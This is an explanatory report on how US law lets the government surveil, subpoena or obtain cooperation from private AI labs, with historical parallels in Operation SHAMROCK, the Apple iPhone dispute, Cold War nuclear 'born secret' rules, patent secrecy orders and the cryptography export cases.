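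Trump has also shown that a president can redirect investigators without a new law. His national security memorandum on political violence has become the framework for investigations and prosecutions, according to Haas (2026) in *How a little-known Trump directive reshaped the government's counterterrorism approach*. The memorandum does not amend the rule on undisclosed participation, but the FBI's exception to that rule depends on a "lawful investigation", so a president who changes what the FBI looks for can affect which organisations its informants enter.

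The US government's stated policy is to cooperate with AI labs. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump's June 2026 memorandum calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies. An agency has little reason to secretly place an officer in a lab that already sends it engineers and lets it test models, so the rule against secretly joining organisations would matter most for a lab that refused to cooperate.

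## Surveillance, demands for records and voluntary cooperation in the United States

US agencies can learn a good deal about an AI lab without placing anyone inside it. They can search its computers, demand its records, read its foreign contacts' messages, buy data about its staff or ask it for information. The law treats a lab's own secrets, such as its model weights and research plans, differently from its customers' conversations.

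| Route | Who approves it | What officials must show | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal search warrant | A judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Whatever the warrant describes, possibly including weights |
| Grand jury subpoena | A prosecutor | Possible relevance to a criminal investigation | The lab's internal documents |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) order | A judge of a secret court | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | The target's messages and files |
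| Section 702 directive | The same court approves the programme, and agencies choose the targets | Reasonable belief that the target is a foreigner abroad, and a foreign-intelligence purpose | The target's messages, including those to and from the lab |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Relevance to a terrorism or counter-espionage investigation | Customer, phone and bank records, but no message contents |
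| Purchase | The agency | Nothing to a court | Staff members' movements and browsing |
| Consent | The lab | Nothing | Anything the lab may lawfully share |

### Warrants and subpoenas

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. It protects business premises as well as homes. To copy a lab's weights without its consent, FBI agents would normally have to persuade a judge that the weights were evidence of a crime, such as theft, and wanting to know how good the model is would not be enough.

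Subpoenas are much easier to get. A federal prosecutor can demand a company's documents for a grand jury without asking a judge first. The company can ask a court to cancel the demand, but a judge will usually reject an objection about relevance if there is any reasonable possibility that the documents will help the investigation. Prosecutors can then pass any foreign intelligence in the documents to the intelligence agencies. There must be a real criminal investigation, so the CIA cannot use this route just because it wants the information.

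Customers' conversations raise a different problem because customers have already given them to the lab. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they voluntarily give their bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that applying this rule broadly would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected. The court has since narrowed the rule in two cases, neither of which concerned chatbots. In 2018 it did so for long-term phone-location records. In June 2026 it went further and held that police generally need a warrant to get location data from a technology company, according to Bomboy's *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (2026).

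The Stored Communications Act probably protects users' conversations with AI models. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and answers are the "contents" of electronic communications under the Act, so investigators need a warrant to get them. Federal agents have acted consistently with this reading. In 2025 they obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a suspect from two prompts, one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent in the OpenAI case may have just copied standard wording from an email warrant. She also worries that a company able to find one account from a prompt could list everyone who had asked something similar.

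### Foreign-intelligence orders

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after the Church Committee exposed decades of warrantless surveillance. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government must normally show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the account or place to be monitored. An American usually counts as an agent only if they knowingly spy or do similar work for a foreign power in a way that may involve a crime.

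An ordinary American lab does not meet this test, but an engineer recruited by Chinese intelligence would. Surveillance of that engineer's work account would also capture colleagues' messages about their research. Court-approved rules limit what agencies may keep about Americans, but investigators could still learn things about the lab that would not have justified an order against it.

The court hears only the government's side of an application, so the protection it offers depends heavily on officials being honest and careful. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

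Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies conduct surveillance without a separate court order for each target. The court approves general procedures for up to a year, and the agencies then choose foreigners abroad as targets and direct American providers to supply the targets' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a community news site's digest of official documents, gives the government's estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

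Under Section 702, the agencies may not target an American lab, or target a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages. But if a researcher in San Francisco writes to a targeted colleague in Beijing, the NSA can collect the exchange. The FBI can later search the collected data for the researcher's name with internal approval but no warrant. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. A federal judge in New York supported a warrant requirement in December 2024, but the surveillance court has rejected the idea, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*.

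Labs outside the United States have much less protection. The NSA could legally target DeepSeek's engineers in China if it had a foreign-intelligence purpose. It could do the same with British staff at Google DeepMind in London, although Britain's close intelligence alliance with the United States makes this less likely.

### Section 702 in December 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that directives already in force remain binding until they expire. The FISA court reportedly approved the latest one-year programme in March, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection. Until then, a provider that refuses to comply can still face a court order and punishment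 for contempt. If Congress does not renew Section 702, the government will then generally need an individual FISA order for each target whose messages it collects this way.

By early December Congress had not restored the law. Some supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill before a new Congress takes office. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicted "a very different 702" if the decision waited until 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want to require a warrant before agencies search the data for Americans.

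The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. But Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel quoted by Michigan Public (2026), said the lapse was "clearly" not a horrific risk, though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk. Shortly before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to prepare an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. Such an order would revive the question of how far a president can authorise surveillance alone, which FISA was meant to settle.

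### Data centres and AI services

The government can send Section 702 directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". In 2022 a company argued that it did not fit the definition, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2023) granted its petition and changed the directive. An appeal court agreed. The published opinions do not disclose what the company does, but The Record reports a widespread belief that the dispute concerned cloud computing data centres.

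Congress responded in 2024 by widening the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists the exceptions, which are hotels and other public accommodation, homes, community facilities and places that serve food. Data centres are not among them. EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that the wording could cover landlords and maintenance workers.

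The Justice Department promised to use the wider definition only for the type of company involved in the 2022 case, and to report to Congress every six months. It described the number of such companies as "extremely small" in a letter that Garland (2024) endorsed as attorney general. The Senate Intelligence Committee recorded the same understanding in Warner (2024), *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement*. These statements may influence a court, but the limit is not in the statute, and a later administration could abandon the promise.

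A data centre that rents computers to an AI lab therefore very probably falls within the text, and perhaps within the promise too. The lab itself may have been covered long before 2024. The older definition already included companies that let users send electronic communications or process data on remote computers, and Pfefferkorn's argument that chatbot companies do at least one of these would apply here too. No published ruling settles the point. The NSA could probably direct OpenAI to supply a foreign target's ChatGPT conversations. Its argument for demanding GPT's weights would be very weak, because the programme collects the communications of foreign targets, and the weights are not communications and do not belong to a foreign target.

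### National security letters

A national security letter lets the FBI demand certain records with only a senior official's signature. The official must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. An investigation of an American may not be based solely on activity that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech.

When the FBI issues a national security letter, communications companies must provide a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, and banks must provide financial records. The FBI could therefore use a letter to learn who had paid a lab or held an account with it, but not what the customer typed or how the model works.

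The letters usually come with an order to keep them secret. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, challenged one he received in 2004. The FBI dropped its demand for the records, but Merrill could not identify himself as the recipient until 2010, or reveal everything the FBI had asked for until 2015. Recipients can now make the government justify the secrecy order to a judge, and the FBI must periodically review whether the order is still needed.

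### Buying what the government would otherwise have to demand

Phone apps and websites sell information about their users to data brokers, who resell it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* notes that an agency can buy location and browsing data with "just a procurement contract". In a letter that Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it buys some records of Americans' internet traffic.

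Location data could show which phones spend the working day at a lab, where their owners live and whether any visit a competitor. It would reveal little about an unreleased model, but it could help an agency decide whom to approach. The Supreme Court's location rulings do not clearly prevent agencies from buying this data, since they concerned data that the police had made companies hand over. A bill before Congress would stop federal law-enforcement agencies from buying personal data from brokers.

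AI makes both purchased and intercepted data more useful. Just Security argues that language models would let the government do more with Americans' messages that it already holds.

### Operation SHAMROCK

From August 1945 to May 1975, three American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of many of the international telegrams they handled. During the Second World War, military censors had screened this traffic openly under wartime law. The Army wanted to keep its access in peacetime, and the companies agreed.

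The Church Committee (1975) found that Defense Secretary James Forrestal met the companies in 1947 and assured them they would face neither prosecution nor exposure, at least under the Truman administration. He said the president approved and that Congress would consider making the practice clearly legal, but nobody introduced the legislation. The companies asked for new assurances in 1949, and there is no evidence that they asked again.

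At first the government sorted paper tapes by hand, looking for telegrams from foreign targets. In the early 1960s two of the companies began storing messages on magnetic tape, which let the NSA search their contents by computer and pick out telegrams that merely mentioned an American on its watch list. The NSA did not tell the companies about the change, nor did they ask about it.

In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider, the committee's investigator, describes how a courier took the train to New York each day and brought the tapes back to the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. Louis Tordella, the agency's former deputy director, told Snider that the companies had acted out of patriotism and never "got a nickel". A retired executive of RCA Global, one of the companies, said that the Army's request had been enough for him.

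A rule against undisclosed participation would not have stopped SHAMROCK, because the government did not need to place anyone secretly in the telegraph companies. A few managers cooperated without their customers' knowledge and gave the government more than a spy in the telegraph office could easily have copied.

FISA and the Stored Communications Act now generally forbid this kind of informal handover, with exceptions such as emergencies that threaten someone's life. But after the attacks of September 2001, telecommunications companies again helped the NSA collect Americans' international communications outside the FISA process. When customers sued, Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity in 2008. A lab's lawyer might reasonably conclude that cooperating in a crisis carries less legal risk than the statutes suggest.

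### What the labs share today

A lab can share its own secrets with the government much more freely than its customers' messages. Labs have given the government early access to models. OpenAI has also handed over its list of launch partners for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has reportedly supplied the NSA with engineers. In November 2025 Anthropic said that it had found Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude and that it had worked with the authorities on the case.

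On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily told the government about encryption findings that a CIA officer could hardly have lawfully joined a lab to learn. This disclosure is the closest modern parallel to penetration by consent.

Unlike SHAMROCK, this cooperation is probably legal and does not require the labs to betray their customers. It is also desirable in some ways, since the government needs to know about a serious flaw in encryption before its enemies do. But after the export controls on Anthropic's models, it is hard to tell how voluntary the cooperation is, and the public sees only what the companies and the government choose to announce.

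### Apple's refusal in 2016

Two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work. The bureau had a warrant, and the county government, which owned the phone, had agreed to the search. But the phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses.

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this protection. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other decisions. Apple had already handed over data from its own servers, but it refused to write the software. It argued that Congress had never authorised such an order and that the tool would endanger other customers. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, published the company's objections on the day of the order.

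The search in the Apple case was lawful, but Apple objected to being made to do the government's engineering. A judge's approval of a search may therefore not settle whether a company must help carry it out. An AI lab could face the same problem if a court ordered it to remove a model's safeguards for investigators. If the government could compel that work, the warrant requirement would protect the lab's customers but do little to preserve the lab's independence.

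No higher court ruled on the question. A judge in Brooklyn sided with Apple in a separate case, and the Justice Department dropped the San Bernardino demand in March after paying an outside party to unlock the phone and obtaining the data. Apple did not have to help, but it also did not establish a right to refuse.

Apple could make its case to the public because the Justice Department had used an open court. Directives under Section 702 require providers to give the "assistance" needed to collect a target's messages and to keep the collection secret. If the government used such a directive to demand new software from a lab, the lab could object before the surveillance court but could not publish a letter like Cook's.

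### Does US law keep the state out?

American law limits the government's access to private AI labs. The CIA may not secretly join an American lab to investigate its domestic work, and no agency may target the lab under Section 702. Investigators normally need a judge's approval to search its computers or wiretap its staff. But prosecutors can demand its documents, and FBI officials some of its records, without that approval. If the lab's managers cooperate, the government can get nearly all of its other information without using any of these powers.

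The claim therefore describes forced or secret entry much better than it describes what the government can find out. It also explains little about Chinese firms, whose managers can cooperate just as willingly, so the legal difference between the two countries is clearest when a company wants to refuse.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises a demand? | A judge for most searches and message contents; officials for many records and for individual Section 702 targets | Security officials; some counter-espionage demands need approval from the head of a city-level or higher office |
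| May the firm challenge it? | Yes, often before handing anything over | It can complain to the agencies or contest a penalty, but no court challenge to a security-service demand is publicly known |
| May it speak publicly? | Often in criminal cases; FISA directives and most national security letters are secret, though companies can publish approximate totals | It must keep intelligence work secret |
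| What does refusal cost? | Contempt penalties, which can grow daily | Fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) for withholding data, possible detention or prosecution, and pressure from other regulators |

The most important difference is the right to challenge the government's demands. The company in the 2022 case defeated the government in a secret court, and the government had to go to Congress to change the law. Congress then gave the agencies most of what they had lost, but the case is still good evidence that judges do more than approve whatever the agencies want.

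Formal penalties are a poor guide to how free a company is. In 2007, Yahoo challenged a surveillance directive issued under the law that preceded Section 702, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. One day's fine would have been more than three times the Chinese maximum for withholding data. But Yahoo could argue its case before judges and appeal. It lost and complied, and the government did not let it disclose the challenge until 2013.

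The difference is much smaller for customers in other countries. The US government could target a European ChatGPT user under Section 702 without a judge approving that choice, and the warrant that reformers want would protect only Americans. If the same person uses DeepSeek's service and the data is stored in China, Chinese security officials can demand it without an independent judge's approval. In both cases, the user will probably never find out.

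## How Cold War secrecy reached work done outside government

The limits on searches and surveillance affect what the government can learn from a private organisation. Whether it can stop the organisation from publishing its own discoveries is a separate question. During the Cold War, American officials tried to prevent such publication in nuclear energy, patents and cryptography. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes their methods in detail.

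Ordinary classification was of little use for keeping private research secret, because it covers only information that the government owns or controls. President Carter's 1978 order on classification explicitly barred agencies from classifying private research that made no use of classified material until the government had acquired a "proprietary interest" in it. To keep such work secret, officials had to use another law or persuade the researchers to agree.

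### Nuclear information that is secret from birth

Secrecy about nuclear fission began with scientists. After German researchers discovered fission in late 1938, American physicists agreed in April 1940 to hold back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. In 1942 the Manhattan Project, the US Army's bomb programme, replaced this informal arrangement with strict controls. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the classification system, these were the first such controls in the United States to cover many employees of private companies and universities.

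Many of the scientists wanted their freedom back after the war. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and let a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), restrict only the related technical details. But early in 1946 the public learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in Canada and the United States. McMahon's committee stopped trying to separate science from technique, and the law that Congress passed that summer created a new category of secret called restricted data.

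The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this category almost unchanged. Unless officials have declassified it, restricted data includes all data on:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Nuclear data that fits the definition is secret without any official classifying it, and stays secret until an official releases it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" or "born classified". Neither act uses these phrases or makes clear that private research is included. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Physics World, writes only that the 1946 law "was open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information is born secret whoever produces it. In 1947 the attorney general told the AEC that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to include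 private work. He suggested adding a few words about the source of the information to remove the doubt, but Congress never added them.

On the broad reading, a physicist who had never dealt with the government could commit a crime by sharing her own idea for a bomb. The author's nationality would not matter either. According to a *Science* article quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, American officials once classified a lecture by a Soviet citizen.

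The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) mostly avoided testing how far its power went. In 1950 it had *Scientific American* burn 3,000 copies of an issue containing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, but Bethe was a consultant to the weapons programme and had agreed to its secrecy rules. After 1954, private companies could see restricted data on reactors if they promised to follow the AEC's security regulations, so the AEC could rely on those promises.

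The gas centrifuge made this harder. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out the isotope used in bombs, and a plant might be small and cheap enough to hide. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop centrifuges. The Atomic Energy Commission could not easily refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and would have taken the market. In 1961 it extended its rules to centrifuge companies that did not want any government data. Its staff later considered forbidding private people to share centrifuge research at all, but rejected the idea because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking people's property without due process or compensation.

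Critics thought that born secrecy was also slowing the development of nuclear power. In 1953 the New York lawyer Oscar Ruebhausen told Congress that atomic data should be "born free", with exceptions for weapons and for anything the AEC could show to be dangerous. In 1956 an official panel proposed limiting born secrecy to weapons. Congress did not change the definition, though the AEC gradually released much of the civilian technology.

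### The hydrogen bomb article

The test that the AEC had avoided came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, worked out the main features of the hydrogen bomb from published material, visits to weapons factories and interviews. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes that he had no security clearance or access to restricted data. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, sent part of his article to the government to check its accuracy. Officials asked the editors to remove the technical material, but the editors refused.

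The government asked a court to stop publication on the theory that the article was born classified. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'*, a newspaper column published during the case, that under this theory the government needed to show only that the article fitted the definition of restricted data and that the publisher had the knowledge the act requires, roughly that the information could harm the United States or help another country. It did not need to show that anyone had classified, leaked or stolen the information.

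In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and replaced it with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The injunction barred the magazine from publishing anything in the article that the energy secretary designated as restricted data. In 1971, the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the Atomic Energy Act expressly provides for injunctions and because Morland's article described a weapon rather than past decisions.

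Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, and he knew that a country would also need huge factories and a lot of money to build a hydrogen bomb. But he reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", according to the encyclopedia article *U.S. v. The Progressive*. If a judge gives that much weight to the worst case, even a small chance of harm could justify censoring almost any serious article about nuclear weapons.

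The information did not stay secret. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on bomb design on the open shelves of the library at the government's Los Alamos weapons laboratory, where officials had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, then wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator. A small Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government abandoned the case the next day because silencing one magazine could no longer keep the information secret. The court dismissed the appeal on 1 October (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979)). *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

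The government had delayed the article for about eight months, and the defendants had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs. But no appeal court decided whether the government may treat private research as secret from birth, so the theory survived but gained little authority. Readers could also infer from the lawsuit that Morland was broadly right, and Physics Today asks whether the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress his drawings.

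### Secrecy orders on patents

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for publishing the invention. In 1917 Congress let the patent office withhold publication in wartime, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended this power to peacetime. Under the act, the government can impose a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application, even if the government did not fund the work.

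A secrecy order on a private invention usually comes about as follows:

1. A patent examiner with a security clearance compares the application with lists of sensitive technologies supplied by defence agencies.
2. If the application seems sensitive, the examiner lets the agencies inspect it.
3. If the head of an agency thinks that publication would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue the order.
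4. The order lasts for up to a year, and the agency can renew it as often as it thinks necessary.

No judge approves the order. An inventor can petition for its removal and then appeal to the commerce secretary, but only three appeals reached the secretary between 1958 and 1980, and the government lifted each order before the secretary decided. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order risks two years in prison.

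The orders vary in severity, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes three types. The mildest lets the inventor use the technical data widely but prevents unlawful export. Another treats the application like any other classified material, and the third is a general order for cases the other two do not fit.

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office statistics. There were 6,149 at the end of 1958. The government imposed 356 new orders in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 125 the year before, though the reason for the increase is unclear. None of the new orders in 2024 was on a private inventor (a "John Doe" order), compared with 25 in 2023. The system therefore mostly affects inventions by government employees and contractors, many of whom already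 work under secrecy rules.

In theory, the inventor can claim compensation both for the government's use of the invention and for damage caused by the secrecy order. But the House Committee on Government Operations found only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, compared with more than 41,000 orders that the military had requested. Defence agencies argued that an inventor whose only likely customer was the government had lost nothing if the government did not buy. An inventor with other possible customers could not show them the invention to find out what they would pay.

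David Pelton Moore's case shows how a secrecy order can destroy a sale. Moore had invented an explosive that used rubber as a binder, and in 1955 he interested the United Mine Workers union in paying for its production. He applied for a patent and received a secrecy order the following March. The order lasted about a year, and Moore testified that it "totally ended" the union's interest. A more recent claim, by the inventors Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, was settled in 2015 for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

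Courts have tested the rules on compensating inventors more than the secrecy orders themselves. In 1958 a federal appeals court allowed the physicist Otto Halpern to sue for compensation while his invention for hiding objects from radar was still under a secrecy order, with a secret trial if necessary. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. After the 2007 fiscal year, the Federation of American Scientists noted that nobody had successfully challenged the constitutionality of orders on private inventors.

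The act has a large gap because it depends on a patent application. The patent office cannot act if an inventor publishes first or keeps the invention as a trade secret. The military used this gap too when an army board decided in 1937 that two inventions by William Friedman, the army's leading codebreaker, were too important for the army to apply for patents on them.

### Cryptography and voluntary review

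In the 1970s university researchers began to publish serious work on codes, a field in which the NSA had worked largely alone. Their most important idea was public-key encryption, in which a user publishes one key for locking messages and keeps secret the key for unlocking them. Banks and computer companies needed better encryption, but foreign governments could also use it to make their messages harder for the NSA to read.

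The NSA first tried to influence research funding. In April 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main government funder of university science, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had already looked for a law granting that control and found none. The NSF agreed to send research proposals to the NSA for comment, but Fred Weingarten, the NSF official they met, said he could not accept secret reviews, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why."

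The dispute became public in 1978. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device with the help of an NSF grant. On 21 April he received a secrecy order requested by the NSA. The order required him to name everyone who had seen his work, but a departmental secretary might have sent his report to anyone who asked. Several students had overheard the telephone call telling him of the order. His university protested, newspapers covered the story, and the government withdrew the order in June.

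Around the same time, Carl Nicolai and two other inventors received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The government lifted the order in October, and the inventors got their patent in 1980.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, gave different explanations for the two orders. He called the one on Davida a bureaucratic error, made by a mid-level employee about material that was already public. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his staff disagreed about it, because he thought the government should "err on the side of national security" when in doubt. He also said an order would not have been considered if Davida had published in academic journals. That was probably true, but it meant the law restrained only researchers who tried to patent their work.

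Inman thought the government had too little power over private cryptography. He told *Science* in October 1978 that he wanted a dialogue with academics, and the magazine reported that the NSA would like authority similar to the AEC's over nuclear information. In a speech in January 1979, he suggested that any new power should apply only to a "central core" of information likely to harm national security. The government would have to prove its case before a judge, perhaps in a special court, and compensate anyone who lost money.

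In May 1978, the Justice Department had already advised the White House that existing export rules were unconstitutional where they required researchers to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately. It added that a narrower system of review before publication might be lawful if it had clear guidelines and proper safeguards. The government did not make this opinion public until February 1980. Inman said the opinion did not bind the NSA.

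Researchers also had no way to check how serious the danger was. Inman said he could not give details without exposing secrets, and the NSA's lawyer asked academics to take it on faith that the risk was real. The House Committee on Government Operations cited the Pentagon Papers case as a reason to doubt such claims. The government's most sensitive example in that case was a decoded North Vietnamese message, which a courier brought to the judge in a locked briefcase. A *Washington Post* reporter then found the same text in a published volume of Senate hearings.

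Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the inventors of public-key encryption, argued that even if the danger was real, secrecy would weaken public encryption and hurt Americans more than it helped the NSA. He thought most important foreign governments already had secure codes or could build them, while the United States had the most computers to protect. Inman's best reply was that academics had not yet found anything new to the government but might catch up over the next decade. He was right about the first point in at least one important case, since Britain revealed in 1997 that its codebreakers had discovered public-key encryption several years before the academics. But the academics needed only a few years to rediscover it, which suggests that secrecy would not have protected the idea for long.

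The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group to look for a compromise, with Davida and the NSA's general counsel among its members. In May 1980 the group voted 7–1 to consider a system for restraining publication, without yet deciding whether one would be desirable. By October it was discussing a mostly voluntary scheme in which authors would send sensitive papers to the NSA. If the two sides could not agree on changes, a panel of five people with security clearances would advise the NSA's director on whether to try to restrain publication. The presidential science adviser would choose three of the panel's members from outside government.

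The group's final report in February 1981 recommended voluntary review without a new law, although Davida dissented. Some researchers then sent the NSA their papers before publication. Others did not, and the NSA had no general power to require them to.

The NSA gained more influence over research through funding. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, that it would not fund parts of his proposal, and NSA director Bobby Inman explained that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman did not want its money because he feared the agency might later try to classify his results. Academics had kept the right to publish, but a researcher who depended on federal grants might still have to deal with the NSA.

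### The encryption cases of the 1990s

The dispute returned when the internet let ordinary people send encryption software around the world. The State Department controlled such software as a munition. It also treated posting the software on a public network as an export, because foreigners could download it.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he did, and at first applied the same rule to his paper explaining the method. Bernstein sued in 1995. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. She also ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

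The government then moved most commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department but kept a licence requirement. A panel of the federal appeal court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein in May 1999. That September, the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but it never issued a new ruling because the government relaxed the regulations in January 2000. The new rules let people publish most freely available encryption source code online after notifying the government. A judge dismissed what remained of Bernstein's case in 2003.

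Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed chapter containing the code, but would need a licence for the electronic version if it included controlled software. In 1998 a trial judge ruled against Junger on the grounds that code is mainly functional, like a device. In April 2000 the appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back for the judge to weigh this protection against the government's interest in security. By then the relaxed rules had removed most of the dispute.

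*Junger* is therefore the stronger precedent, although *Bernstein* is better known. *Junger* establishes that source code is speech, but a court might still accept a narrow restriction on code if the government could show a serious danger.

By 2000 researchers could publish encryption methods and most of the code implementing them. The government still controlled some products and exports to certain countries, and its rules had slowed the spread of strong encryption during the 1990s. It is unclear how much the lawsuits caused the government to loosen those rules, because American software companies also wanted to sell strong encryption abroad and could point to foreign competitors that already did.

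### How contractors came inside the system

Companies accepted secrecy in return for contracts, so most secret work outside government did not require any of these disputed powers. The present arrangement, the National Industrial Security Program, dates from 1993 but continues a Cold War system.

A company can obtain a facility clearance, such as the one Anthropic received from the Pentagon, only if a government agency or a contractor with its own clearance sponsors it for work that requires classified information. Officials then examine who owns and controls the company and investigate its senior managers. The company appoints a security officer and signs an agreement to follow the government's rules. Each employee who will see classified material must get a personal clearance and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

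A company with a facility clearance still needs separate approval to store classified documents in its offices and to run classified computer systems. For the most sensitive intelligence work, it also needs a specially built room that prevents outsiders from listening in.

Compartments limit each person with a clearance to particular programmes, so an engineer with a top-secret clearance may not know what a colleague in the next room is building. Lockheed worked this way on Corona, the first successful American spy satellite programme, which returned its first film from space in 1960. The public knew the launches as a scientific project called Discoverer, and the government did not declassify Corona until 1995. A company could thus run a large secret programme while still operating openly.

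Contract secrecy can also restrict a company's ordinary business. In the 1960s the Conductron Corporation of Michigan made radar-absorbing tiles for a military aircraft. The tiles themselves were classified because a laboratory could have analysed them. By 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap, and the Air Force faced a bill of about $650,000 to destroy waste tiles at various sites. Melting them would have left metal on the furnace walls, making the furnace classified too. Conductron also saw commercial uses for the material but could not tell most engineers that it existed. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but a secrecy order on the patent application lasted until 1975.

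The government's power over a contractor's employees is even greater, because losing a clearance can end a career. William Greene was an engineer and vice-president at a company that made military equipment. The Navy withdrew his access to classified information in 1953, relying partly on informants he could not question. He had to leave the company, and the best job he could find, as a draftsman, paid about a quarter of his old salary.

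In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that neither Congress nor the president had authorised this procedure. President Eisenhower responded with an order that gave contractors' employees a better chance to contest the evidence. But in 1988, in a case about a Navy employee, the court held that a government appeals board could not review the merits of a decision to refuse a clearance. So people can sometimes challenge how officials reached a decision, but they have little chance of persuading a court that they deserve a clearance.

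The government can enforce a secrecy promise more easily than the born-secret theory. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the pre-publication review he had agreed to. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but Snepp still had to give up his profits.

### The case for open science

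In the early 1980s the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology from universities and scientific conferences. Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, warned scientists in January 1982 that they might face a public backlash and harsher laws if they did not accept some form of review. His examples included crop projections as well as computers and lasers. That August, researchers withdrew more than a hundred papers from an engineering conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected.

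The National Academy of Sciences asked Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to lead a study of the problem. His panel included former defence officials and received classified intelligence briefings. In its September 1982 report, the panel agreed that the Soviet Union had obtained much valuable American technology, but found that open scientific communication had contributed very little of it. Most had come through routes such as espionage and illegal purchases of equipment.

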